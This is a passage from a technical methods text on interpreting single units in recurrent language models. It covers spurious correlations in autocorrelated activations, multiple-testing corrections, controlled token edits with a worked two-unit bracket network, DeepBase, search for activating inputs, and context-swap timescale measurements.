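Some series have no useful effective sample size. A cell's value can wander indefinitely if its forget gate stays at 1, as it nearly does in some cells that Karpathy and colleagues examined. *Correlation, regression, and cointegration of nonstationary economic time series* (Johansen, 2007) describes simulations by Yule in which the correlations between some wandering series seem never to settle on a value, even when the series are independent. A longer text would not make the correlation reliable if the cell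 and the feature both wandered in this way.

### Swapping documents and shifting labels

Neuroscientists face the same difficulty because both firing rates and behaviour drift slowly during a recording. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a satirical demonstration from 2021 in which Guido Meijer found that 70% of neurons in the mouse brain correlated with the price of cryptocurrency. Harris (2020), in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, simulated ten drifting neurons and unrelated behaviour over 200 trials. The standard regression test found a significant relationship in all 1,000 simulations.

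Harris defines a correlation between two series as a relationship that holds consistently across repeats of an experiment, rather than across time points within one recording. For a language model, the nearest equivalent of a repeat is a separate document. The researcher should reset the network's state before each document so that nothing carries over from the last one. The researcher can then estimate a margin of error by repeatedly sampling whole documents with replacement and recalculating the correlation each time. This margin accounts for any pattern of autocorrelation within a document.

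A researcher can also test the correlation directly by measuring how well the unit's trace on each document matches that document's quotation labels, then repeating the calculation with the labels swapped between documents. If the unit follows quotations, its trace should match the document's own labels better than another document's. Harris's version of this test needs at least five recordings, which give 120 possible arrangements, and it produced no excess of false positives in his simulations. Five documents are easy to find, but documents of different lengths need trimming before their labels can be swapped.

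The swap test can show that a correlation is not a fluke, but it doesn't remove confounders. The line-position unit would pass easily, since lines break at different places in different documents and swapping the labels would destroy the match. Differences between whole documents can also produce misleading correlations. Harris gives the example of successive recordings in which both signal quality and the animal's performance get worse. In a mixed corpus, if a unit's activation was higher in fiction than in manuals, it would tend to match the labels of the document it was recorded on, because fiction also has more dialogue.

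With only one long text, the researcher can slide the labels along the trace instead. If the unit follows quotations, the match should be best with no shift. Harris's cautious version shifts the labels by up to 19 steps in either direction and counts a result as significant at the 5% level only if the unshifted labels match the trace better than all 38 shifted ones. This gave false positives in under 3% of his simulations. It detected a real relationship in all simulations where behaviour switched between two states, and in 89% of those where it varied continuously.

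This method is valid only if at least one series is stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour doesn't depend on its position in the text. An encyclopaedia article that opens with a definition and ends with references doesn't meet this condition. The shifts should also be long compared with the quotations, since moving the labels of a 230-character quotation by 19 characters hardly changes them. Moving the end of the series round to the beginning avoids losing data but creates an artificial jump where the ends meet. Harris found many more false positives with this circular version.

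In his most reliable method, the experimenter generates one of the series at random, then compares the measured correlation with those from fresh series generated by the same random process. This is the only method he describes that can show a causal relationship. Neuroscientists often can't use it because they can't control when an animal runs or what it chooses, but a researcher with a trained network can choose every token.

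### Picking the best of thousands of units

A search through many units produces false hits even when each test is valid. If a researcher tests 4,096 units against one feature and keeps those with $p$ below 0.01, about 41 will pass even if none responds to the feature. Testing 20 features gives about 820 false hits. If the feature and every unit also have a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.95, treating 10,000 tokens as independent raises the false-positive rate from 1% to about 56%, so about 2,300 of the 4,096 units would pass for a single feature.

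Picking the unit with the highest correlation also tends to overstate how closely it is related to the feature. With an effective sample size of 512, the strongest of 4,096 units that vary independently of one another and are unrelated to the feature would typically have a correlation of about 0.17 with it. If a report gives only that unit and its correlation, readers can't tell this chance result from a modest but real relationship.

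The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here requires $p$ below about 0.0000024. A less strict approach limits the expected share of false hits among the units that pass. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real* (2025) applies this approach to features that a second network extracts from a language model's activations. It reports 129 features at a false discovery rate of 10%, so on average no more than a tenth of features selected this way should be false.

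*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people. Without a correction for the number of tests, the analysis found parts of the brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The 2025 paper reproduces the mistake with a copy of BERT with random weights. On 300 sentences from film reviews, some components of its activations correlated with sentiment at $p < 0.05$, though according to the paper, a correction for multiple tests would probably remove these correlations.

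In a second experiment in the paper, sentiment probes on the trained BERT beat chance at every layer, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on 100 copies with random weights. Chance was therefore the wrong baseline. A researcher could run the same check on a recurrent unit by randomising the network's weights 100 times, finding the unit that best tracks the feature each time, and counting how often it does at least as well as the best unit in the trained network. This also accounts for picking the best of many units, because the researcher searches the same number of units in every random network.

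Comparing a unit with those in random, untrained networks shows whether training produced the association, but not whether a token causes the activation. Untrained recurrent networks also mix incoming tokens into their state, so swapping a token will usually change their units' activations too. A unit that doesn't stand out in this comparison may still respond to the feature.

A simpler remedy for selection is to retest the selected units on held-out text, as Hahn and Baroni did with their boundary units. On average, 0.4 of the 41 false hits would pass a second, independent test at the same threshold. The researcher has to fix the feature, the cut-off and the timing before this test, because trying several versions on the held-out text would introduce selection again.

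The training and test data must come from different documents. In Harris's simulations, training a predictor on randomly chosen time points and testing it on the rest gave false positives every time, because almost every test point had a close neighbour in the training set. Splitting the data into continuous blocks of time still gave false positives in 54% of simulations for behaviour that switched between two states, and in 92% for behaviour that varied continuously. Splitting by document does not remove confounding, however, so the line-position unit would show 75% and 33% again on new text with the same layout.

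### The token just read and the token expected next

A unit that correlates with a token may record the token's arrival or reflect a prediction that it will come next. The drop in Karpathy's "www" neuron might record the arrival of the first "w" or reflect the network's prediction of another, and his reading combines the two. He noted that the network made very confident predictions throughout "http://www.", so in this context the character that has just arrived and the one the network predicts next almost always occur together.

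The state at a given position can't depend on later tokens, but it can correlate with them because text is predictable. In English, "u" nearly always follows "q". A unit whose activation is high just after the network reads "q" will therefore correlate with the next character being "u", whether or not the unit helps predict it. If someone misaligns the activations with the text by one position, the unit will seem to respond to "u". The safest convention is to state whether each activation comes from just before or just after the network reads the character beside it.

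Calculating the correlation at several lags doesn't necessarily identify the token responsible either. If a slow unit responds to an opening quotation mark and holds its value, it will correlate with the characters of the quotation over a wide range of lags. The lag with the highest correlation may depend more on the typical length of quotations than on when the unit changed.

Even if a unit reflects the forecast, tokens in the text still cause it to activate, because the network computes the forecast from the tokens it has read. The two interpretations differ in which texts should activate the unit. After the "q" in "Iraq", a unit that records "q" should be high, while one that follows the forecast of "u" should be lower if the network has learned the word. After "yo", where "u" is a likely continuation, only the unit that follows the forecast should be high.

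The researcher can also compare the unit's activation with the predicted probability of a character, as Kementchedjhieva and Lopez did for their word unit, instead of with the character that actually came next. A high correlation would still not show that the unit contributes to the prediction. For the same reason, *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) relies on interventions to study models that reason through internal activations rather than written text.

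Correlations are harder to interpret in text that the network generated itself. The unit can affect the probabilities from which the next character is drawn, and that character then affects the unit, so a correlation can arise from influence in either direction. Harris and Miller (2023), in *Conditional Randomization Tests for Behavioral and Neural Time Series*, deal with a similar problem in experiments where an animal's earlier actions determine what it sees next. They resample each stimulus from the probabilities that applied at that moment. Testing which tokens activate a unit is easier with text that the network did not write, such as a novel, because the unit can't influence the next character.

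### When adjustment is enough

With the weights and starting state fixed, a unit's activation in a recurrent network depends only on the text so far. Unlike in most observational research, every possible confounder is therefore in text the researcher already has. But the researcher can't hold all of that text constant by looking for matching examples, because a particular run of 100 characters hardly ever occurs twice outside stock phrases. Matching only the last three characters is feasible, but a cell that holds its value for 230 characters may depend on something much earlier.

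Statistical adjustment can be enough when there are few plausible confounders, each can be measured precisely from the text, and the feature occurs both with and without each one. Line position and quotation meet these conditions in most prose. The question should also be about a typical difference over a body of text, rather than the effect of one token in one passage. The adjustment still needs a valid test, and Harris notes that neither swapping recordings nor randomising one series works directly when a third series is related to both of the series being compared.

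He describes an approximate alternative for repeated recordings. Applied to documents, it would compare them two at a time. The researcher first removes from the unit's trace whatever a linear combination of the two documents' line positions can predict. If quotation matters beyond line position, the remainder should still match the quotation labels of its own document better than those of the other. This method accounts for autocorrelation and line position, but not for a confounder that nobody has measured.

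An experiment is necessary when the features always occur together in ordinary text, when the unit may depend on a long stretch of earlier text, or when the claim is that a particular token caused a particular activation. Joshi and colleagues point out that interventions on language models can require many runs and people to label the outputs. But changing a token and recording one unit's activation takes only one more run and no human labelling.

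## Changing tokens and comparing the activations

A single swap shows how one token affected the unit in one text. Testing a general claim, such as "this unit turns on at the second of two opening brackets", requires a set of swaps for which the claim and competing explanations predict different activations. It also requires control swaps, which are comparable edits that leave the feature unchanged. Ming and colleagues found that a single word generally changes almost every unit in their network, so a change in a unit's activation means little until the researcher knows how much control swaps change it.

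### Planning the comparisons

The researcher first writes down the hypothesis and at least one alternative that also fits the unit's activations on ordinary text. For Karpathy's link unit, the two alternatives described earlier are that it responds after a delay to any single "[" and that it responds to any doubled punctuation mark. The texts worth running are those for which the explanations predict different activations, such as "[x" and "((".

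The obvious place to measure the effect of a possible trigger is just after the changed token. If the unit may hold its value, the researcher should also measure it several tokens later, because an edit can delay a response rather than prevent it. Saving the whole trace is easy, but the researcher should choose the position for the main comparison in advance, because picking the position with the largest difference afterwards is another form of selection.

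There are four basic ways to edit a text, and each changes more than the feature of interest:

| Edit | Example | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | "[[a" becomes "[xa" | The text gains an "x" as well as losing a bracket |
| Insertion | "[[a" becomes "[x[a" | Every later character moves one place later |
| Deletion | "[[a" becomes "[a" | Every later character moves one place earlier |
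| Reordering | "x[[a" becomes "[x[a" | The moved characters have new neighbours and positions |

Substitution is usually the best change to try first because it leaves every other token in the same position. Reordering suits hypotheses about token order because both versions contain the same tokens.

Each test edit should have a control edit that is as similar as possible but leaves the feature intact. If the hypothesis is that a unit responds to conjunctions, replacing "and" with "or" is a control, and replacing it with "with" is a test. If both edits change the unit's activation equally, the unit is responding to some other property of "and". Sometimes no control edit is possible at the same position. For example, only "[" can complete a double bracket, so a control for the link unit has to change something nearby, such as the letter after the brackets.

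The network must start from the same state for every version of a text, with training noise switched off. If the researcher pads short texts to a common length, every version also needs the same padding, because the network processes padding as input.

For context $i$, let $x_i^{\text{test}}$ and $x_i^{\text{control}}$ be the two edited versions. Subtracting the token effect of the control edit from that of the test edit gives

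$$D_i = a_{j,t}(x_i^{\text{control}}) - a_{j,t}(x_i^{\text{test}})$$

because the activation on the original text appears in both effects and cancels. The original run is still worth keeping, since it shows how far the control edit moved the unit.

Each $D_i$ is exact, but the contexts are a sample, so the average $D_i$ has a margin of error. The average also doesn't show how much the effect varies between contexts. Suppose $D_i$ is 0.8 in 150 contexts and 0 in the other 50. The mean is 0.6, with a 95% interval of about 0.55 to 0.65, yet no context has an effect in that range. The standard deviation of 0.35 would show that the effect depends on something in the context, and a plot of all 200 values would show this more clearly. Contexts from the same document may be similar, so the margin of error should come from resampling whole documents.

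The last step is to repeat the test on new contexts and new words, keeping the hypothesis, position and measure the same. Mueller recommends held-out data that differ from the original data in controlled ways. His advice is about tests on a network's components, but it applies equally to tests on tokens. For example, a researcher who developed a hypothesis on encyclopaedia articles could test it on novels.

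### A network small enough to check by hand

A network with two units, $a$ and $b$, illustrates several of the difficulties. It reads one character at a time. Let $u_t$ be 1 when the character at position $t$ is "[" and 0 otherwise, and let $v_t$ be 1 when it is "]" and 0 otherwise. Both units start at zero and follow

$$a_t = u_t, \qquad b_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } u_t + a_{t-1} + 2b_{t-1} - 3v_t > 1.5 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

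Unit $a$ is on when the current character is "[". Unit $b$ turns on when the current and previous characters are both "[", because each adds 1 to its sum and the total exceeds the threshold of 1.5. Once unit $b$ is on, its previous value adds 2 to the sum, which keeps it on until a "]" subtracts 3.

| Text | Sum at each character | Value of $b$ at each character |
|---|---|---|
| "[[a" | 1, 2, 3 | 0, 1, 1 |
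| "[xa" | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| "x[a" | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| "[x[a" | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| "((a" | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| "[[[a" | 1, 2, 4, 3 | 0, 1, 1, 1 |
| "[[a]" | 1, 2, 3, −1 | 0, 1, 1, 0 |

The results for "[xa" and "x[a" show that one bracket is not enough to turn $b$ on. The two brackets must also be adjacent, because $b$ stays off in "[x[a". That text is one character longer than "[[a", but length does not explain the difference, because "x[[a" has the same four characters as "[x[a" in a different order and $b$ is 1 at its final letter. The result for "((a" rules out a response to any doubled punctuation mark, and the last row shows that "]" ends the response.

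Replacing the first bracket of "[[a" with "x" lowers $b$ at the letter from 1 to 0, and so does replacing the second. Each bracket therefore has an effect of 1. Replacing both also lowers $b$ by 1, not by 2. To describe this properly, the researcher needs all four combinations, which is the simplest example of a factorial design:

| Value of $b$ at the letter | Second character is "[" | Second character is "x" |
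|---|---|---|
| First character is "[" | 1 | 0 |
| First character is "x" | 0 | 0 |

The first bracket has an effect of 1 when the second is present and 0 when it is absent. The interaction is the difference between these two effects, which is 1. Averaging the effects would give 0.5, which is not the effect in either case.

At the letter "a", $b$ is 1, so a picture coloured by activation would highlight the letter, even though it contributes nothing to the activation. Replacing it with "x", "(" or "[" leaves $b$ at 1. Only "]" lowers $b$, because it turns the unit off.

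### When removing a cause changes nothing

Deleting any one bracket from "[[[a" produces "[[a", and $b$ is still 1 at the letter. A researcher who deleted one character at a time would conclude that none of the brackets matters. Substitution gives a different picture:

| Text | Characters replaced | Value of $b$ at each character |
|---|---|---|
| "[[[a" | None | 0, 1, 1, 1 |
| "x[[a" | First | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
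| "[x[a" | Second | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| "[[xa" | Third | 0, 1, 1, 1 |
| "x[xa" | First and third | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Replacing the middle bracket turns $b$ off because it breaks up both adjacent pairs. Deleting it leaves $b$ on because the outer brackets become adjacent and form a new pair. Replacing either the first or the third bracket alone has no effect on $b$ at the letter, but replacing both turns it off.

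The traces also show that the first and third brackets have different roles. Without the first, $b$ turns on one character late. In the original text, the first two brackets turn it on before the third can. Philosophers call this preemption. It is as if one of the two rocks in Mueller's example had reached the bottle first. Measuring $b$ at the second character as well as at the letter reveals the first bracket's effect, which would be missed by measuring only at the letter.

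Testing pairs of tokens finds this kind of redundancy, but the number of combinations rises quickly. A 20-token sentence has 190 pairs and over a million possible subsets. Mueller suggests greedy search as a compromise for network components. Applied to tokens, it would delete the token with the largest effect, then repeat the search on those that remain. On "[[[a", deleting any one bracket changes nothing, but deleting a second turns $b$ off, so the search has to continue even when a step has no effect. A quicker check is to add a suspected cause to a text without it. Changing "xxxa" to "[[xa" turns $b$ on, which shows that one pair of brackets is sufficient.

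The omission score of Kádár and colleagues, introduced earlier, has the same weakness because it relies on deletion. For a sentence $S$, and the same sentence $S_{\setminus i}$ without its $i$-th word, it is

$$\text{omission}(i, S) = 1 - \cos\big(h_{\text{end}}(S),\; h_{\text{end}}(S_{\setminus i})\big)$$

where $h_{\text{end}}$ is the hidden state at an end-of-sentence symbol. A large score can correspond to a real change in output. When they deleted "baby" from a caption about a baby on a bed with a laptop, the closest image to the network's prediction changed from a baby to a man lying on a bed.

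A score of zero is harder to interpret. If "[[[a" ends with such a symbol, deleting any one bracket leaves the final state of the two-unit network at $(a, b) = (0, 1)$, so all three brackets score zero. Something similar may explain why the second nouns in conjunctions score low, which Kádár and colleagues attribute to the second noun sharing its contribution with the first. Deleting each noun from a caption separately, and then both together, would test this.

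The omission score is also insensitive to changes in single units. In a state of 1,024 units with equal magnitudes, reversing the sign of one changes the score by only about 0.002. To study one unit, a researcher can instead compute the difference between its activations with and without the word.

### How DeepBase checks a proposed unit

*DeepBase* (Sellam, Lin and colleagues, 2018) combines a search for units with a test based on control edits. The user writes each hypothesis as a function that labels every token. For example, a function for the keyword SELECT in a database query gives 1 on each of the keyword's letters and 0 elsewhere. DeepBase then measures how closely each unit's activations match the labels, using correlation, a probe or another statistic. In one set of speed tests, it compared up to 194,560 pairs of units and hypotheses. Sellam and colleagues warn that searches like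 this produce false positives, so DeepBase checks the highest-scoring units in a separate step.

This step keeps the text before position $k$ fixed and replaces the token at $k$ in two ways. The baseline replacement leaves the label unchanged, while the treatment replacement changes it. In "He watched Rick and Morty", with a hypothesis about conjunctions, the baseline might be "or" and the treatment "chicken". If $s_k$ is the original token, the two changes in activation are

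$$\Delta_k^b = \text{act}(s_k^b) - \text{act}(s_k), \qquad \Delta_k^t = \text{act}(s_k^t) - \text{act}(s_k)$$

The null hypothesis is that, over many texts and replacements, the baseline and treatment groups come from the same distribution. Sellam and colleagues measure their separation with a silhouette score, which compares distances within each group with distances between the groups. A score near 1 means the groups are well separated, and a score near 0 means they overlap. The score doesn't give a $p$-value, but a researcher could obtain one by randomly exchanging the baseline and treatment labels within each text many times and recalculating the score each time.

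They tried the method on a 16-unit network trained to predict the next character in strings such as "0(1(2((44))))", where each digit gives the current nesting depth. An extra term in the training objective pushed four of the units to follow a chosen hypothesis, so the researchers had an approximate answer to check the method against.

In the first test, the hypothesis was that the current character is a parenthesis. The baseline swapped "(" and ")", and the treatment replaced "(" with a number. The two sets of changes in activation formed clear groups for the units DeepBase selected, but overlapped considerably for the same number of randomly chosen units. The selected units had higher silhouette scores than the random ones no matter how strongly the extra term had influenced training.

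Sellam and colleagues also used the method to reject the hypothesis that the units detect a nesting level of 4, which almost coincides with the character "4" in these strings. The baseline replaced "4" with another digit, and the treatment replaced it with "(". The two replacements produced indistinguishable changes in the activations, so they concluded that the units had learned to recognise the character "4" rather than the nesting level.

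That conclusion is plausible, but the silhouette score alone can't establish it. The two sets of changes would overlap if both replacements turned the units off, as the conclusion implies, but also if neither did. The size of the changes would distinguish these cases. Placing a "4" at a shallower level would also help distinguish them, because a unit should turn on there if it recognises the character but not if it tracks level 4.

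A third hypothesis was the current nesting level. The units DeepBase selected for it did no better than random ones, and Sellam and colleagues point out that this hypothesis is nearly the same as the network's task. If most of the 16 units help to track nesting, random units are a poor comparison group.

In *I Like the Way You Think!*, Sellam, Lin and colleagues used Luigi, a forerunner of DeepBase, to repeat Karpathy's search on Linux source code. In an LSTM with 128 units, they found about a dozen that matched common structures, including one for comments (unit 53) and one for parentheses (unit 127). They proposed checking such units by altering the text so that the label under test changes while the labels of all the other hypotheses stay the same. They report no results from this check for units 53 and 127. The check is stricter than DeepBase's, which keeps the text before the token fixed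 but lets the replacement differ in any number of ways.

### Words that differ in several ways at once

Besides being a different part of speech from "and", "chicken" is longer and rarer, refers to an object, and makes the sentence ungrammatical. "Or" is close to "and" in all these respects. A unit that responded to rare words would therefore pass the conjunction test, because replacing "and" with "chicken" would change its activation and replacing it with "or" would not. "With" is a better replacement because it is short, common and grammatical in that position, but a single pair of words will always differ in some other respect.

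A factorial design separates features by crossing them. Suppose a unit seems to respond to positive words, and a researcher compares "The food was superb" with "The food was bad". The unit's activation is 0.7 for "superb" and 0.2 for "bad". These invented results for all four combinations show why the comparison misleads:

| | Common word | Rare word |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | "good": 0.2 | "superb": 0.7 |
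| Negative | "bad": 0.2 | "dismal": 0.7 |

The effect of sentiment is zero among common words and among rare ones. The effect of rarity is 0.5 in both rows. In the first comparison, the positive word was also the rare one, so this difference looked like an effect of sentiment.

Each cell needs many words, because any single word has its own spelling, sound and associations. Testing ten words in twenty contexts each gives 200 runs, but the sample for a claim about positive words in general is still only ten words. The margin of error should reflect variation between words as well as between contexts. Mueller similarly advises against data built from a few templates or drawn from one domain.

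Each two-valued feature doubles the number of cells, so five features make 32. With ten words per cell and 50 contexts per word, that requires 16,000 runs, which is manageable for a small recurrent network. Language limits the design more than computing time does, because some cells stay empty. English, for example, has no common twelve-letter conjunction. A researcher can invent words for a character-level network, but a word-level network usually treats every invented word as the same unknown token. Sentences that vary in grammatical number suit factorial designs particularly well, because a singular noun often becomes plural with the change of one letter.

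### Insertions and deletions that shift the text

Sellam and colleagues found that one unit in an English-to-German translation network tracked sentence length. Deleting any earlier word would change such a unit's activation at the end of the sentence, so the unit would appear to respond to every word. A researcher testing whether it responds to adjectives might delete "black" from "the black dog is running" and see the activation change only because the sentence is shorter.

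A length-matched control solves this problem. To control for an insertion, the researcher inserts a different token at the same place. A test of whether adding "not" affects a unit, for instance, might use "now" as the control. For a deletion, the researcher can delete a different word nearby, or replace the original word instead of deleting it. Length means the number of tokens the network reads. In a character-level network, a five-letter word needs a five-letter replacement. In a network that reads word pieces, two words with the same number of letters may contain different numbers of pieces.

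Position also matters when comparing deletions within a sentence. In the published version of their study, Kádár and colleagues fitted a regression to predict omission scores and tested it on other captions. For the pathway that predicts the next word, word identity alone explained 36% of the variance, and adding position raised this to 70%. For a simpler model that adds up word vectors regardless of order, the figures were 65% and 66%.

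They attribute much of the position effect to measuring at the end of the sentence, where a network that predicts the next word depends most on recent words. A higher omission score for a later word may therefore reflect its position rather than the word itself. Comparing different words in the same position avoids this problem. Finding out how long an earlier word's influence lasts requires measurements at several distances from that word.

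### Edited text unlike the training text

In the strings that Sellam and colleagues used, all four opening parentheses come before any closing one. Replacing "(" with ")" therefore always creates a sequence that the grammar can't produce, even though this was the baseline edit, meant to leave the feature intact. Many edits to English text have the same problem. Deleting "masterpiece" from "It's a masterpiece." leaves "It's a .", which few networks will have had in their training data.

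Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, agree that when a researcher alters the input to a single trained network and the output changes, the alteration undoubtedly caused the change. They object to how people interpret the result. People expect it to reflect what the network learned from its data, but on inputs unlike that data, the output also depends on the random starting weights and the designers' choices.

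They illustrate this with a classifier trained to judge the sentiment of single words. If a researcher measures each word's importance by replacing it with a special mask symbol, every score depends on the network's output for that symbol. But the symbol never occurred in training, so the network had no chance to learn an output for it. The same problem could arise in testing a recurrent unit if the researcher replaced words with a symbol whose vector was still at its random starting value.

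Their main remedy is to include edited inputs in training, which lowered accuracy by an average of only 0.7 points across six datasets. However, this produces a different network with different units, so someone studying a unit in an existing network has to choose better edits instead.

One option is to use replacements that are likely in context. Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, draw them from a language model and average the classifier's output over them. Applied to a unit, their approach gives

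$$a_{j,t}(x) - \sum_v p(v \mid x_{\setminus s})\, a_{j,t}(x^{s \to v})$$

where $p(v \mid x_{\setminus s})$ is the probability that the language model gives to token $v$ at position $s$, based on the rest of the text. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (2020) uses almost the same sum, calculated over the vocabulary rather than from samples, and skips replacements whose probability falls below a threshold.

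This choice changes the results substantially. Harbecke and Alt compared importance scores from their method with scores from deletion on three tasks. The average correlation was 0.60 for judging whether one sentence follows from another, 0.52 for sentiment and 0.25 for grammatical acceptability. The methods therefore disagree, but the correlations don't establish which is right. Averaging over replacements can also hide large differences between them. When Harbecke and Alt replaced "forced" with "cold" in "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending", the classifier was almost certain that the review was negative. With "warm", the probability it assigned to a negative review was 0.0007.

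Likely replacements can preserve the feature that the researcher wants to remove. In Wikipedia's source, by far the most likely character after "[" is another "[". If a language model assigns it a probability of 0.99, and every other character lowers the link unit's activation by 0.8, the weighted average effect is only 0.008. The researcher can avoid this problem by averaging separately over replacements that keep the feature and those that remove it, rescaling the probabilities within each group. These two groups also provide the control and test edits for the main comparison.

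If the network was trained to predict the next token, the researcher can record the probability it assigns to each edited token and to the few tokens that follow, then choose test and control edits with similar probabilities. If a unit merely responds to surprising text, both edits should change its activation by similar amounts. Similar probabilities alone don't make a pair suitable, since two equally likely words may still differ in meaning, length or grammar.

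Later work on larger models supports this. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) reports that erasing or masking important words often produced text outside the expected distribution for Gemma-it, an instruction-tuned language model. Replacements from a model trained to edit text stayed within that distribution. These experiments, like those of Harbecke and Alt, used transformers and measured their outputs, so they don't show how much unlikely text distorts tests of single recurrent units.

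### Searching for inputs that activate a unit

The tests so far start from a hypothesis and a text to edit. A researcher can also search for the inputs that activate a unit most, including inputs that don't appear in any existing text. For the two-unit network, it is easy to try every string of length three. The five characters "[", "]", "(", "a" and "x" form 125 such strings, and eight of them leave $b$ on at the end. All eight contain "[[", and the only string that contains "[[" but leaves $b$ off is "[[]". A researcher can find the rule from these results without guessing it first.

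Testing every possible string soon becomes impractical as strings get longer. The 87 characters of the *War and Peace* model can form 658,503 strings of three characters, but about five billion of five. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, instead used gradient ascent, which repeatedly calculates how a small change to the input would affect the activation and changes the input in the direction that raises it.

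Words don't allow small changes, because nothing lies between "horse" and "house". Adjusting the vectors that stand for words avoids this difficulty but produces vectors that belong to no word. When Poerner and colleagues tried it, the average cosine similarity between the results and the nearest real word vectors was only 0.24. Their best method gives every word in the vocabulary a weight at each position:

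$$p_t = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\log \text{softmax}(x_t) + g_t}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $x_t$ holds adjustable scores for the words, $g_t$ is random noise from a Gumbel distribution and $\tau$ is a temperature. The softmax turns scores into positive weights that sum to 1. As the search lowers the temperature, nearly all the weight moves to one word, so the input becomes more like real text. At the end, the search keeps the highest-scoring word at each position. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* criticises this restriction to real words as a strong constraint on the search. The restriction is useful for testing token effects, because the researcher can feed the result to the network as text and then edit it.

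Poerner and colleagues applied the method to a new version of Kádár and colleagues' two-pathway caption network. They found five-word inputs that produced higher activations than the best ones in the captions, both for individual output units and for groups of hidden units, with $p < 0.001$ in all four comparisons. They used groups of hidden units because single GRU units easily reach the limit of their range. Many inputs may activate such a unit equally strongly, so the one a search returns may not be typical.

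Their most interesting result concerns the output unit that scores "race" as the next word. The best input in the captions was "finish line at a horse", which scored 9.45. The search found "horsed horseback motocycles enthusiast they", which scored 13.32 and suggests that motorcycle racing also activates the unit. The captions had shown only horse racing. But the string also contains horse words, so its higher score doesn't show how much the motorcycle word contributed. Replacing that word, and then trying ordinary captions about motorcycles without horses, would answer the question.

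Search is a good source of hypotheses, but controlled edits are still necessary to test them. *Neuron to Graph* (2023), a later method for transformer neurons, starts with texts that strongly activate a neuron and builds a compact record of the activating tokens and the earlier tokens they depend on. The record marks places where some token must be present but its identity doesn't matter. Researchers can also use the record to predict the neuron's activations on other text, then compare the predictions with the real activations. In other recent methods, language models write the test texts.

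## How earlier words alter and prolong a response

A word can affect a unit for many tokens, and it can also change how the unit responds to later words. Swapping a single token and measuring the unit immediately afterwards may miss both effects. Researchers have measured how long the first effect lasts by replacing all the text before a passage. To study how words such as "not" change later responses, they have compared the effect of the same later word after different earlier ones.

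### Swapping the text before a shared passage

If a network reads the same passage after two different openings, any difference between its activations on that passage must come from the openings. *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models* (Chien, Zhang and Honey, 2020) uses this to measure how long earlier text affects each unit. The design comes from neuroscience. Dominey (2021) recounts in *Narrative event segmentation in the cortical reservoir* that people heard the same part of a story after different beginnings, and their activity in some brain regions took more than ten seconds to align.

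The main model was an LSTM with two layers of 650 units, which Gulordava and colleagues had trained on Wikipedia to predict the next word. Chien and colleagues took 77 long sentences from an English translation of *Anna Karenina*, each with two parts joined by ", and". The second part was always longer than 25 words. In one condition, the network received the original sentence. In the other, it received the same second part after a piece of text from elsewhere in the novel, and the researchers tried 30 such pieces.

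At each word of the shared part, they averaged the absolute difference between a unit's activations in the two conditions. They fitted an S-shaped curve to these averages and defined the unit's timescale as the time the curve takes to fall to half its maximum. For example, if the difference starts at 0.4, reaches 0.2 after five words and ends near zero, the timescale is five words.

Their printed formula sets the halfway level at $(Y(0) - Y(24))/2$, where $Y(t)$ is the height of the curve $t$ words into the shared part. This is half the starting value only if the difference has fallen to zero by word 24. If it falls from 0.4 to 0.2, the formula gives a level of 0.1, which the curve never reaches in those 24 words. The timescales of the slowest units are therefore the least certain. A timescale also doesn't indicate the size of an effect, because a unit whose difference starts at 0.004 can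 have the same timescale as one that starts at 0.4.

### How quickly the units converge

Chien and colleagues computed timescales for 635 of the 650 units in the second layer. About 70% had timescales under three words, and about 13% had timescales over seven. The activations of a few units still differed substantially after more than 20 shared words. They repeated the test on a character-level LSTM from Hahn and Baroni, where over 63% of units had timescales under three characters and fewer than 15% had timescales over ten. The slowest unit had a timescale of 50 characters.

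The timescales in the word-level network were fairly stable. They correlated at 0.82 with timescales measured on Wikipedia sentences. Dividing sentences after the 15th token, instead of at ", and", gave a correlation of 0.83.

*Multi-timescale Representation Learning in LSTM Language Models* (2020) estimates timescales from average forget gate values instead of context swaps. In an LSTM trained on the Penn Treebank, over 90% of units had timescales under ten tokens. The forget gate determines only how long a cell keeps its own contents, whereas a context swap also captures influence that reaches the unit through other units. Still, both methods suggest that long timescales are rare.

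Punctuation made a large difference. When the replaced text ended with a full stop, most units had timescales near zero. Chien and colleagues suggest that the units reset at the start of a sentence. The training data may explain this. The Wikipedia test set that came with the model consists of unrelated sentences, and if the training set did too, carrying information past a full stop would not have improved the network's predictions.

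Similarly, Liu and Ding found in *Information Integration in Large Language Models is Gated by Linguistic Structural Markers* that large language models' predictions depend mainly on words within the same sentence or clause. *Large language models transition from integrating across position-yoked, exponential windows* uses word swaps to estimate how far back such models integrate text. Neither result concerns recurrent units, but both are clear reasons to control sentence boundaries in a context swap.

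### What convergence leaves open

A long timescale shows that something in the earlier text still affects the unit, but the swap replaces at least ten words at once, so it doesn't show which word has this effect. Replacing the words one at a time, with control edits like those described earlier, would narrow down the candidates.

Chien and colleagues also compared each original opening with the same words in random order. Most units had similar timescales whether the opening was shuffled or replaced. They concluded that the units respond mostly to which words occurred, rather than how they fit together. A unit that kept a fading sum of its inputs would have similar timescales in both tests, but so could a unit that responded to word order. The size of the difference in activation would be more informative, because if order hardly mattered, shuffling the words should change the activation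 much less than replacing them does.

Earlier text can also still matter after a unit's activations converge. In the two-unit bracket network, unit $b$ is 0 after either "[" or "x". If "[a" follows, $b$ turns on one character later in the first case but stays off in the second, because unit $a$ carried the information about the earlier character. Chien and colleagues excluded 14 units that either showed no difference before the shared text or showed a growing difference once it began. Both patterns are expected when an earlier word enables a later one to trigger a response.

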